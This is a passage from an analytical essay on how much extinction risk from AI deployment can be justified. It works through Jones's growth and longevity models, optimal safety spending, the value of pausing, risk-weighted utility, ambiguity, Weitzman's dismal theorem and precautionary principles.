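Cheaper goods and medicines can reach people who own no shares. They also suit Hansson's approach, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a fair system of risk may have to make up for inequalities caused by disease and disability. But someone who cannot afford a new drug even at a lower price bears the risk without that benefit.

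The best-known promises from AI companies are closer to philanthropy than to compensation. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent, an arrangement similar to a windfall clause. It dropped the cap in a restructuring completed in October 2025. The non-profit received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and promised an initial $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting against the risks of AI. Shared equally, $25 billion is about $3 per person worldwide. At $10 million per statistical life, $3 would compensate each person for a risk of death of about 1 in 3.3 million.

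Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Medical research funded by these gifts could help many people, but the donors choose the recipients, and people exposed to the risk gain no right to payment. Governments also collect a share of AI profits through ordinary taxes, but most of that money stays in the countries where the companies pay tax, while the risk of a global catastrophe falls on everyone.

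### The people who lose if a company holds back

Refusing to deploy a system also harms people who did not consent. If the system would have led to a cure, some patients will die because a company or regulator held the system back.

Contractualism makes this reply surprisingly strong. A patient who is certain to die without the system has a much larger complaint than someone who faces a 1% risk of death. If different people's complaints can't be added together, one such patient's complaint could apparently justify a 1% risk of extinction, with an expected loss of 83 million lives. This is very hard to believe, which suggests that the number of people affected must count in some way, at least when their complaints are similarly serious. Some contractualists accept this.

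Once the number of lives counts, the size of the catastrophe is crucial. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose the system would prevent 1% of these deaths, or 600,000 a year. A 1% risk of a catastrophe that kills 9.9 million people means 99,000 deaths in expectation, and the system would prevent that many in two months. It would take about 140 years to make up for a 1% risk of extinction. Delay is also justified only if it makes the system safer. If the system would be just as dangerous a year later, waiting would allow 600,000 deaths without reducing the risk.

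Nozick's factory example suggests that society would owe the developer nothing for delaying a medical AI system, but the patients who need it have a stronger claim. Nozick proposes that people who ban someone from an important everyday activity to protect themselves should make up for the disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis if they stop a person with epilepsy from driving. By analogy, a society that delays the system might owe patients the best alternative treatment available. It could not compensate those who die waiting, just as a developer could not compensate those killed in a catastrophe.

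## How much extinction risk economic models accept for growth and longer lives

A society that deploys a powerful AI system is much like a person who accepts extra pay for a risk of death. The payment is faster growth and perhaps better medicine, and the risk is that everyone dies. In *The AI Dilemma*, Charles Jones of Stanford examines when society should continue the rapid progress of AI and when it should stop, including how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking (Jones, 2024). He uses simple models to find out which assumptions the answer depends on, and does not claim to have found the right level of risk. The figures below come from the working paper (Jones, 2023).

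In the running-time model, society chooses how long to run a dangerous AI. In the deployment model, it decides once whether to deploy the AI. The two models give similar results for growth, but only the deployment model includes longer lives.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

Suppose an AI makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as it runs, but also brings a risk δ of human extinction each year. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times its starting level, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To keep the algebra simple, Jones assumes that society picks T and faces all the risk at once. If it survives, everyone gets the higher consumption immediately and permanently.

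Running the AI for one more year raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g. It also adds a probability δ of losing everything. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by annual consumption. The expected loss is then δ × v, so another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g

and society should stop when v reaches g/δ. Population size and the discount rate drop out, because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

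Jones starts with v at about 6, based on a $10 million value of a statistical life, 40 remaining years and US consumption of $40,000 per person. He sets g at 10%, five times the long-run US growth rate, and δ at 1%. Society should therefore run the AI until a year of life is worth 10 times annual consumption. How long that takes depends on γ, the curvature of utility:

| γ | Best running time | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
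| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With logarithmic utility (γ equal to 1), v is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 only when c is e^4, or about 55. For comparison, US output per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. With γ equal to 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.6, so life becomes too valuable to gamble with after a much smaller rise in consumption.

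The results are also very sensitive to the annual risk. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below the starting value of 6, so society should never switch the AI on for any of the three values of γ. If δ is 1.5%, society with logarithmic utility should run the AI for less than seven years, at a total risk of about 10% instead of 33%. Jones describes his values for δ as "completely made up", and no survey is precise enough to distinguish 1% a year from 2%.

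The 33% result depends just as much on the starting value of life. The US health department values a year of life at $611,000, almost 11 times the $56,000 of consumption per person that Jones uses in a later paper. At that ratio, society would leave the AI off even with logarithmic utility and a 1% annual risk.

### One decision for rich and poor

The model has one planner and a population with identical incomes. Jones points out that people at different incomes would choose differently, because the poor have more to gain from growth. With γ equal to 2, a person who consumes half the US average has a v of 2.5 and would want to switch the AI on at any annual risk below 4%. The limit is about 1.7% for the average American and less than 0.8% for someone who consumes twice the average.

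At a 1% annual risk, the richest of these three people would refuse and the other two would go ahead, but all three would share the risk of extinction, so the planner has to override someone. The calculation also assumes that everyone's consumption grows by 10% a year. If most of the growth went to the owners of AI companies, poorer people would bear the same risk for much less gain, and their apparent willingness to accept it would disappear.

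### Growth that would happen anyway

In the running-time model, consumption doesn't grow without the AI, which makes the AI look better than it should. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, lets consumption grow by 2% a year whenever the AI is off and spreads the risk over the years the AI runs. A year of AI then adds 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10, and extinction destroys a future that would have kept improving without the AI.

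The largest change is in the case with nearly logarithmic utility (γ of 1.01), 10% growth and a 1% annual risk. The best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, which lowers the total risk from about 31% to 14%. In another case, the planner no longer switches the AI on. The change matters much less when AI growth is 30% a year, because 2% is small by comparison.

### A single decision to deploy

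In the deployment model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction at the moment it deploys the AI. If it survives, it keeps the benefits permanently. The formula for the cut-off risk is now:

cut-off risk = 1 − (value of the future without AI / value of the future with AI)

Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so that life expectancy is 100 years. He also discounts the future by 1% a year, net of births. With γ equal to 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, and the value of the future without AI, measured in years of today's consumption, is

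7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325

The 0.02 combines discounting with mortality. The 0.04 adds the 2% growth rate to this, because 1/c shrinks as people grow richer. If AI raises growth to 10%, the second term becomes 1/0.12 and the total rises from 325 to about 341.7. The highest extinction risk the model accepts is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

In Jones's model, permanent growth at five times the normal rate makes the future only about 5% more valuable, because utility is already at 6 and cannot exceed 7. Even infinite consumption, which economists call a singularity, would raise the future's total value only to 350. The table gives Jones's cut-off risks for both kinds of growth, with and without a halving of mortality.

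| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

All of these cut-offs are above the 1% risk in the example release, but Jones's AI brings far larger benefits. The example release brings a one-time gain of $1 trillion, which is roughly 1% of a year's world consumption, or 0.01 on the scale where the future is worth 325. If the bad outcome were extinction, the cut-off for that release would be about 0.003%, or 1 in 32,500. So a developer can't cite Jones's figures to justify a 1% risk of extinction from an ordinary product, even a very profitable one.

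### What wages and surveys say about γ

If γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that a large literature in economics uses values of γ above 1. But Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York points out in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2025) that γ determines how fast the value of a statistical life rises with income. Studies find that this value rises by 0.5% to 1% when income rises by 1%, which implies a γ of only about 0.3 to 0.8 in Jones's framework.

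With γ equal to 0.8 and an annual risk of 1%, utility in the running-time model eventually grows by 2% a year, which more than makes up for the risk. The best choice in the model is then to run the AI forever, although this makes extinction almost certain. That result is absurd, and the evidence for these values comes from people with ordinary incomes, so it seems more reasonable to doubt that the values hold at higher incomes than to accept the conclusion.

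The same doubt applies when γ is 2, where the low cut-offs depend on a fixed ceiling on how good life can be. Houlden mentions the economist Philip Trammell's objection that new products may raise the ceiling, since unlimited wealth buys a better life today than it could have 1,000 years ago. If AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the cut-off for infinite consumption would rise from 7% to about 19%.

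### Why longer lives count for so much

Halving mortality raises the extinction risk the model accepts far more than infinite consumption does, unless γ is close to 1. Jones (2025) explains in slides that people need more years to enjoy what they already have, rather than a fourth flat-screen television. Extra consumption adds little once utility is near its ceiling, whereas each extra year of life is worth as much as the one before it, apart from discounting. The years of life that medicine adds can also be compared directly with the years that extinction would take away.

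Halving mortality from 1% to 0.5% lowers the combined rate of discounting and mortality from 2% to 1.5%. This makes the future a third more valuable, so a 25% risk of losing it cancels the gain. Faster growth adds a little more value, raising the cut-off to 29% when γ is 2 and 26.5% when γ is 3.

The benefit is an assumption, and an ambitious one. Life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years as soon as society deploys the AI, and without AI medicine never improves. Relaxing these assumptions in Jones's formula, with γ equal to 2 and 10% growth, gives the following cut-offs:

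| Effect on mortality | Cut-off risk |
| --- | --- |
| Halves immediately | 29% |
| Halves after 20 years | 23% |
| Halves with AI, but would fall by a quarter without it | 18% |
| Falls by a tenth | 10% |
| Has a 10% chance of halving | 8% |
| Does not change | 4.9% |

A delay makes surprisingly little difference to how much risk the models accept. The probability that AI will deliver the medical gains matters much more, and so does the progress medicine would make without AI. To justify a double-digit risk on these grounds, a company would need good evidence that its system will greatly extend lives and that safer systems could not do the same.

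### Existing people and future generations

The 25% figure can also be derived from one selfish person's choice, without any assumption about future generations. Someone who discounts their own future by 1% a year and faces a 1% annual risk of death would accept a 25% chance of dying now to halve that annual risk.

Welfare in the deployment model is the sum of everyone's utility, including that of people not yet born, so it depends on how many people are alive in each future year. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so the population grows faster when fewer people die. If people instead had fewer children and the population grew no faster than before, lower mortality would not raise this sum, and the highest extinction risk the model accepts for γ equal to 2 would fall from 29% back to 4.9%. Which figure is better depends on whether longer lives lead to a larger population, and on whether a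 larger population is better.

Lower discounting greatly widens the gap between the cut-offs with and without halved mortality. Jones reduces the discount rate net of births from 1% to −0.45%, which gives much more weight to the distant future. For infinite consumption alone, the cut-off with γ equal to 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more of what the planner values. With halved mortality, it rises from 30% to 91%, because the faster-growing population offsets nearly all the discounting and the value of the future with AI grows almost without limit.

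Jones checks whether permanent population growth is responsible for this by considering a world where the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the population once, and a utilitarian would accept a risk of extinction of up to 50% in exchange. The utilitarian still counts twice as many living people as twice as good. Houlden shows that, in the running-time model, this way of counting implies that running AI for another year would never make things worse if AI raised population growth by as much as it raised the annual risk of extinction.

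Other ways of counting future people lead to much more caution. Shulman and Thornley warn that one common argument from the value of future generations goes too far, since it implies reducing the risk of existential catastrophe even if that requires extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They think democratic governments cannot base policy on it. Both extremes are good reasons to begin the analysis with existing people, though the result will be incomplete.

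Jones also acknowledges that his models treat a shared risk of death the same as separate individual risks. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and he says a model reflecting this could have lower cut-offs.

### How much to spend on safety

A society that intends to deploy AI can also pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts by comparing AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4% of its output to address a mortality risk of around 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that large.

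The full working paper (March 2025) derives a formula for the best share of GDP, s, to spend each year:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of an average person's remaining life in years of consumption, about 180 ($10 million divided by $56,000). η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a 1% risk and an η of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of GDP.

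In practice η changes as spending rises, because society does the most effective things first. Jones therefore specifies how the risk responds to money. If society spends X years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^X]

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending and φ is the share that money can remove. The first full year of GDP removes a fraction ξ of the removable part. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and the danger arrives after 10 years.

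The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, or 1.58 years of GDP altogether. This removes two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves a 0.67% chance of extinction. The baseline counts only people alive today. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change from the baseline | Best annual spending |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15.8% of GDP |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
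| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year of GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as everyone alive today | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen parameters. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of that risk that could be removed from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. With initial risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

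In 33% of the simulations, the best amount was zero. This happens when even the first dollar buys too little safety. As an approximation, society should spend nothing if

ξ × T × W < 1

where T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and W is what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, as a fraction of annual GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were five times less effective, or the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be below 1. Solving the baseline exactly puts the turning point at an initial risk of about a quarter of 1%.

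The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast for 2030 is below that point if AI progress is slow and above it if progress is rapid. The forecast covers a shorter period and a smaller catastrophe than Jones's model, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the model's zero-spending result could apply in practice.

In an interview for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports that Jones still recommends spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is," Jones said, but he was sure it was far above current spending. The case for spending more seems well supported. The 8.1% average is much less secure, because it would mean spending about $2.5 trillion a year, and Jones has no data on how much that would reduce the risk. He treats every share of the risk that money could remove, from 0% to 100%, as equally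 likely, which amounts to assuming that spending can remove up to half the risk on average.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare the risks and economic results of a range of scenarios for transformative AI. They find that even unlikely catastrophes justify very large spending on safety, and that in some cases a representative person would prefer never to develop the technology. This agrees with Jones on the main point, but it is not independent evidence about how dangerous AI is or whether the spending would work.

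### What a safety budget would buy

Spending on safety may also mean slowing AI. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development. Joshua Gans, an economist who attended a conference where Jones presented the paper, says the only known way to reduce the risk is to slow the improvement of AI dramatically. If he is right, the main loss would be slower growth and later cures rather than money spent on research, and a formula that treats AI-driven growth as fixed would understate that loss. Gans thinks the reason society isn't slowing AI down is that its economic value is too high.

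Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger, but questions whether society values avoiding extinction as highly as Jones does. She roughly estimates that about $3 billion of U.S. spending on avoiding asteroid strikes lowered the chance of Americans being wiped out within ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. That saves about 4,000 lives in expectation, which implies a value of $0.75 million per life, compared with $7.5 million for Jones.

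The low figure could mean that people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths. It could also mean that voters have trouble judging very small probabilities and so put little pressure on governments. Chevalier doesn't choose between these explanations, but she cites a survey in which 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority and only 9% thought NASA should not do it. The survey result fits the second explanation better. Either way, spending is a poor guide to what people would want if they understood the risk.

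Her other objection is that no single planner exists. A country that spends money to prevent extinction protects everyone, including countries that pay nothing. The US and Europe, for example, pay for nearly all asteroid defence. The problem could be worse for AI, because a country that restricts its own developers might encourage poorer countries, which have more to gain from growth, to take bigger risks. Jones's percentages are therefore best read as what a cooperating world should spend, and a government acting alone would probably spend less.

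### When waiting is better than deploying

A cut-off risk is based on a choice between deploying now and never deploying. But society can also wait, so a release with a risk below the cut-off may still be a mistake if it would be safer later. Jones mentions this possibility and suggests that his calculations apply once delay can no longer lower the risk.

Houlden adds a pause to the running-time model. He assumes that AI brings 30% growth and a 1% annual risk, and that a six-month pause for safety work would lower the annual risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of his cases, the pause reduces the discounted value of the future, with losses of around 0.4%. It raises that value only when utility has little curvature (low γ) and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. The largest gain is 3.27%. When γ is higher, the planner runs the AI for only a few years anyway, so a slightly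 lower annual risk makes little difference.

He then lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the annual risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In one case, a five-year pause lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.6%, and in another, a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27%. In the original results, pausing rarely seemed worthwhile. In August 2025, Houlden reported that his code had returned locally best answers and missed better ones. He said a corrected version finds pauses that the original missed, so the published table understates the case for pausing.

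In the deployment model with γ equal to 2, a one-time risk of 4% is below the 4.9% cut-off for growth alone. If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, the best choice is still to wait about 11 years, until the risk is about 1.3%. If it reduces the risk by only 2% a year, waiting gains nothing. The speed of safety research can therefore matter more than whether the risk is below the cut-off.

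Society loses more by waiting if AI would lengthen lives. If AI would halve mortality, society should deploy it immediately at a 4% risk, even with safety improving by 10% a year. At a 20% risk, which is also below the cut-off for that case, society should wait about 14 years, until the risk is close to 5%. The medical benefits therefore justify a shorter wait and a higher final risk, but not immediate deployment at every risk below the cut-off.

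Waiting can also help by revealing how dangerous the AI is. Uncertainty about the probability matters a great deal when society can learn before it commits, although a one-time choice based on expected value depends only on the average probability. Suppose the AI is equally likely to carry no risk or an 8% risk, which averages to 4%. With γ equal to 2 and only growth at stake, deploying immediately is worth 3.0 years of today's consumption more than never deploying. Waiting five years to find out, and then deploying only if the AI is safe, is worth 6.8 years. Waiting would still be worthwhile if the answer took 25 years.

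Nobody can undo extinction. If society could switch the AI off after a bad sign and recover, it would lose much less by deploying early. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show that it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large benefits and large costs when those costs are at least partly irreversible. Their argument also covers harm that isn't total, including losses from which a society recovers only slowly.

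But learning may require some deployment. Lashkari notes that information about a likely disaster develops together with the decision to adopt. A laboratory could study a system for years and still miss dangers that appear only once millions of people use it. Houlden doubts that a pause would make AI safer without investment in safety research. A delay is easiest to defend when a developer can name the tests it will run or the protections it will build, and say which results would change its decision.

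## How attitudes to risk change the decision

The example release has an expected value of zero, yet few people would be indifferent to it. Economists use "risk aversion" for two different reasons to refuse it. One is the curvature of utility, which makes large losses count for more than their dollar amount. The other is risk attitude, the weight a decision-maker gives to bad outcomes beyond their probability. Someone can have a cautious risk attitude even after measuring every outcome in well-being, which already accounts for curvature.

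Jones's cut-offs, which fall steeply as γ rises, reflect curvature alone. A cautious risk attitude would lower them further.

### Extra weight on bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility separates the two. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) illustrates it with a man choosing between a dull, stable job worth 4 units of utility and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (1 unit), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly higher than the stable job's.

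The same 4.01 can come from starting at the worst outcome and adding improvements. The man is sure of 1 unit. He has an 80% chance of getting at least 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2, and a 1% chance of 1 more on top. Expected utility multiplies each improvement by its probability p. Buchak multiplies it by r(p) instead, where the function r describes how much the person cares about the best p-share of outcomes. If r(p) = p², the start-up is worth

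1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10

and the man takes the stable job. If r(p) = √p, it is worth 4.88 and he joins the start-up. His utilities and probabilities are the same in both cases.

In the example release, the worst outcome is −99 and there is a 99% chance of doing better than that by 100. Treating dollars as utility, to leave curvature out, a decision-maker with r(p) = p² values the release in trillions of dollars at

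−99 + 0.99² × 100 = −0.99

and refuses it. Squaring the probability has a simple meaning: the result is the average of the worse of two independent tries. The worse of two tries is a catastrophe 1.99% of the time, so this person treats a 1% risk almost as if it were 2%, and the cut-off risk falls to about half of 1%.

The most extreme attitude is maximin, which means comparing options only by their worst outcomes. It corresponds to setting r(p) to zero for every probability below 1.

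| Decision rule | Value of the example release | Cut-off risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r(p) = √p (risk-seeking) | +$0.50 trillion | 1.99% |
| Expected value | 0 | 1% |
| r(p) = p² | −$0.99 trillion | 0.50% |
| r(p) = p³ | −$1.97 trillion | 0.33% |
| Maximin | −$99 trillion | zero |

The effects of curvature and risk attitude compound. In the society with $200 trillion to consume, a γ of 2 alone gives a cut-off of about 0.5%, and adding r(p) = p² halves it to 0.25%. In Jones's deployment model with γ equal to 2, the same function would lower the cut-off from 4.9% to about 2.5% if AI only sped up growth, and from 29% to about 16% if it also halved mortality. However, combining the two adjustments can count the same caution twice, because economists often estimate γ from how people invest or buy insurance, and those choices may already reflect both curvature and risk attitude.

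People have long disputed whether it is rational to give bad outcomes extra weight. A central example is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences, because the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. Someone with r(p) = p² can have both if $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much to them as $1 million.

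Buchak regards such people as consistent and thinks expected utility leaves out something they reasonably care about. She rejects the reply that expected utility can accommodate them if the outcomes include feelings, such as the regret of ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million. She also rejects the charge that people who follow her theory will knowingly accept a sure loss. Even if she is right, her theory permits many risk functions, so p² is only an illustration here. Anyone using the theory to set a limit on AI risk still has to defend a particular function.

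### When nobody knows the probability

So far we have assumed that the 1% probability is known. Most people also dislike not knowing the odds, which is called ambiguity aversion. In Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment, they would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins.

Suppose experts can say only that the risk of the example release lies between 0.1% and 5%. For a risk q, the expected value in trillions of dollars is 1 − 100q, which is +0.9 at the lowest risk and −4 at the highest. A very ambiguity-averse decision-maker would consider only the −4 and refuse, while a very optimistic one would consider only the +0.9 and release. Someone between these extremes could take a weighted average of the two values and would then release only if the −4 got less than about 18% of the weight.

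Someone neutral about ambiguity would average over the possible risks, but the average depends on how likely they think each value is. If they consider every value in the range equally likely, the average risk is 2.55% and the release loses $1.55 trillion in expectation. If they spread their belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a risk between 0.1% and 0.2% is as likely as one between 1% and 2%, the average is 1.25% and the expected loss is $0.25 trillion. The median of those same beliefs is only 0.7%, which would justify the release. A developer that reports its median as a "best guess" can therefore make a release with an expected loss look worthwhile.

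Sometimes people cannot estimate even a range of probabilities. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, they can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who has written on this problem for over 20 years, ends *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) with what he calls a "(mildly desperate) request for help" from decision theorists. The paper lists AI among the problems that such uncertainty may affect, and describes maximin as a tempting response.

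Maximin is a poor general rule. It would forbid the example release even if the chance of the loss were one in a trillion. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls it a "terrible idea" for most regulation because it is likely to make people worse off, but finds it attractive under some conditions. Maximin is redundant when the worst case is bad enough that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already favours eliminating it. It is more useful when nobody can assign probabilities, but even then it is hard to defend if the precaution means giving up very large gains. AI may well involve both unknown probabilities and very large gains.

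### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Ordinary expected utility can also produce extreme caution. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed that under certain conditions the possibility of disaster outweighs everything else, however small its probability. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

The argument starts from the common assumption that future growth in consumption follows a bell curve. If people knew how wide the curve was, extreme falls would be so improbable that they would hardly matter. But people have to estimate the width from limited observations, and the true width might be much larger than their estimate. Allowing for this uncertainty gives a fat-tailed distribution, in which probability shrinks slowly as outcomes become more extreme. As consumption falls towards zero, the value of one more unit rises faster than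 the probability of such low consumption falls. People should then be willing to give up an unlimited amount today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. Collecting more data delays this problem but doesn't remove it, because data seldom include the extreme cases.

The theorem holds only if consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero, people are averse to risk at every level of consumption, and prior knowledge isn't strong enough to rule out a very wide curve. If γ is above 1, the expected loss of utility is also infinite.

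William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, thinks these conditions seldom hold. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) uses a simpler example to show why fat tails alone don't make the expected loss infinite. Suppose each further tenfold fall in consumption is 1,000 times less likely than the one before. If γ is 2, each fall is also about 10 times worse, so it adds only a hundredth as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total is finite. If γ is 5, each fall is 10,000 times worse and adds 10 times as much, so the total is infinite. In general, the total is infinite only if γ exceeds one plus the Pareto parameter, which measures how fast the probability shrinks and is 3 in this example. Weitzman's tail is much fatter because it applies to the logarithm of consumption.

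Nordhaus estimated how fat real tails are using falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimate of the Pareto parameter was about 4.2 for falls of more than 15% and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. With these values, an infinite expected loss would require a γ above roughly 5.2 or 3.4 respectively, which is higher than most economists use. The estimates are useful evidence about wars and depressions but weak evidence about AI, because the most extreme observations all come from Liberia, which could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid, whereas there would be no outside world to help after a global catastrophe.

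His other argument is against utility functions that treat zero consumption as infinitely bad. They imply that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even when the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nobody would agree to that, so he prefers to treat zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. Weitzman had already answered a similar criticism from Nordhaus's *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that Nordhaus uses the same family of utility functions in his own climate model. If the function is unreliable near zero consumption, so is Nordhaus's advice on extreme warming.

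Extinction caps the loss from AI, since people cannot lose more than everything they value, and this cap makes the expected loss finite. Weitzman also sets a cap, using a level of consumption below which people die, but warns that the expected loss is still huge and depends on the cap. With γ equal to 2 and a value of life of 100 times annual consumption, that level is about 1% of today's consumption, and one more unit of consumption at that level is worth about 10,000 times as much as it is today. If the value of life is instead 1,000 times annual consumption, because it represents a whole civilisation, one more unit is worth about a million times as much as it is today.

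The total loss, which matters more for a decision about a release, is less sensitive. At Jones's figure of 180 years of consumption for a person's remaining life, a 1% risk of extinction is an expected loss of 1.8 years of consumption per person, and a 0.01% risk is a loss of about a week's. Because the loss is capped, a small enough probability of extinction no longer outweighs everything else. The cap would be far higher if future generations count, and it would not hold if some outcomes are worse than extinction. Otherwise, the decision again depends on the probability of extinction and the size of the loss.

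Climate scientists can use physical evidence to put an upper bound on the first of these. Nordhaus uses 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by at most about 12°C. AI has no comparable record. Nordhaus doesn't discuss AI in detail, but he lists "robotic enslavement" among the events that shouldn't be ignored just because their probability is small.

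### Precaution when both choices are dangerous

Regulators rarely work with risk functions or fat tails, and many prefer a rule of thumb. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) proposes that when catastrophic outcomes are possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians may delay without good reason when precautions cost money now and help only in the distant future, and probabilities may be unknown. The first two are errors that an accurate expected value would correct, so only the third is a reason to take more precautions than expected value would justify.

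Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk, and require regulation even without evidence that significant harm is likely. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that these versions give no guidance, because doing nothing creates risks too. A principle that forbids every serious risk would forbid both releasing an AI system and withholding it. Sunstein still thinks it is worthwhile to pay to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, as governments do with terrorism (*Paralyzing Principle*).

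A variation on the example release illustrates the objection. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a pandemic that would cost $99 trillion, and that releasing the AI system would prevent it. The release still carries its own 1% risk.

| Decision rule | Release | Refuse | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value | 0 | −$0.495 trillion | Release |
| r(p) = p² | −$0.990 trillion | −$0.988 trillion | Almost a tie |
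| Maximin | −$99 trillion | −$99 trillion | Tie |

The two choices are now tied under maximin, because they have the same worst case. A decision-maker therefore has to compare the probabilities, which the precautionary principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

The objection is weaker when the two choices are not symmetrical. A company that holds a system back can usually release it later, whereas extinction is permanent. A vague possibility of AI preventing a pandemic is therefore not enough to make the choices symmetrical. Defenders of a release would need to show that the pandemic, or whatever other danger they cite, is likely to arrive before a safer system does, and that the system they want to release would reduce that danger.

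### Caution on behalf of other people

People may take whatever risks they like with their own savings, but an AI developer mostly risks the lives and savings of strangers, who disagree about risk. Some philosophers argue that anyone deciding for strangers should assume those people are cautious, because exposing an unwilling person to danger is worse than preventing a willing person from taking a risk. They can't assume everyone is as cautious as the most cautious person alive, who might refuse every risk, so they need to explain which attitudes to risk are reasonable.

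Caution can also mean giving up large expected gains. Suppose each release has a 0.7% risk of catastrophe instead of 1%, so that its expected net gain is $0.3 trillion. A government with r(p) = p² would refuse each release considered alone but accept 250 independent ones as a package, because good and bad outcomes would partly average out. Refusing them all would forgo an expected $75 trillion. This is a good argument against weighting bad outcomes more heavily in decisions that a government makes routinely. However, the package would bring one or two catastrophes on average, and the argument fails if a catastrophe means extinction, which no later gains can offset.

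It is also unclear whether to apply the risk attitude to each person or to society as a whole. If each person faced the 0.7% risk independently, each would either gain about $120 or lose about $11,900. A person with r(p) = p² would value this gamble at about −$48 and refuse it. But the world as a whole would almost certainly gain about $300 billion, so a planner with the same attitude who looked only at the total would approve. If everyone won or lost together, both would refuse. Applying the risk attitude to the total therefore treats a shared catastrophe as worse than separate accidents with the same expected harm. The official values of a statistical life don't include a premium for this.

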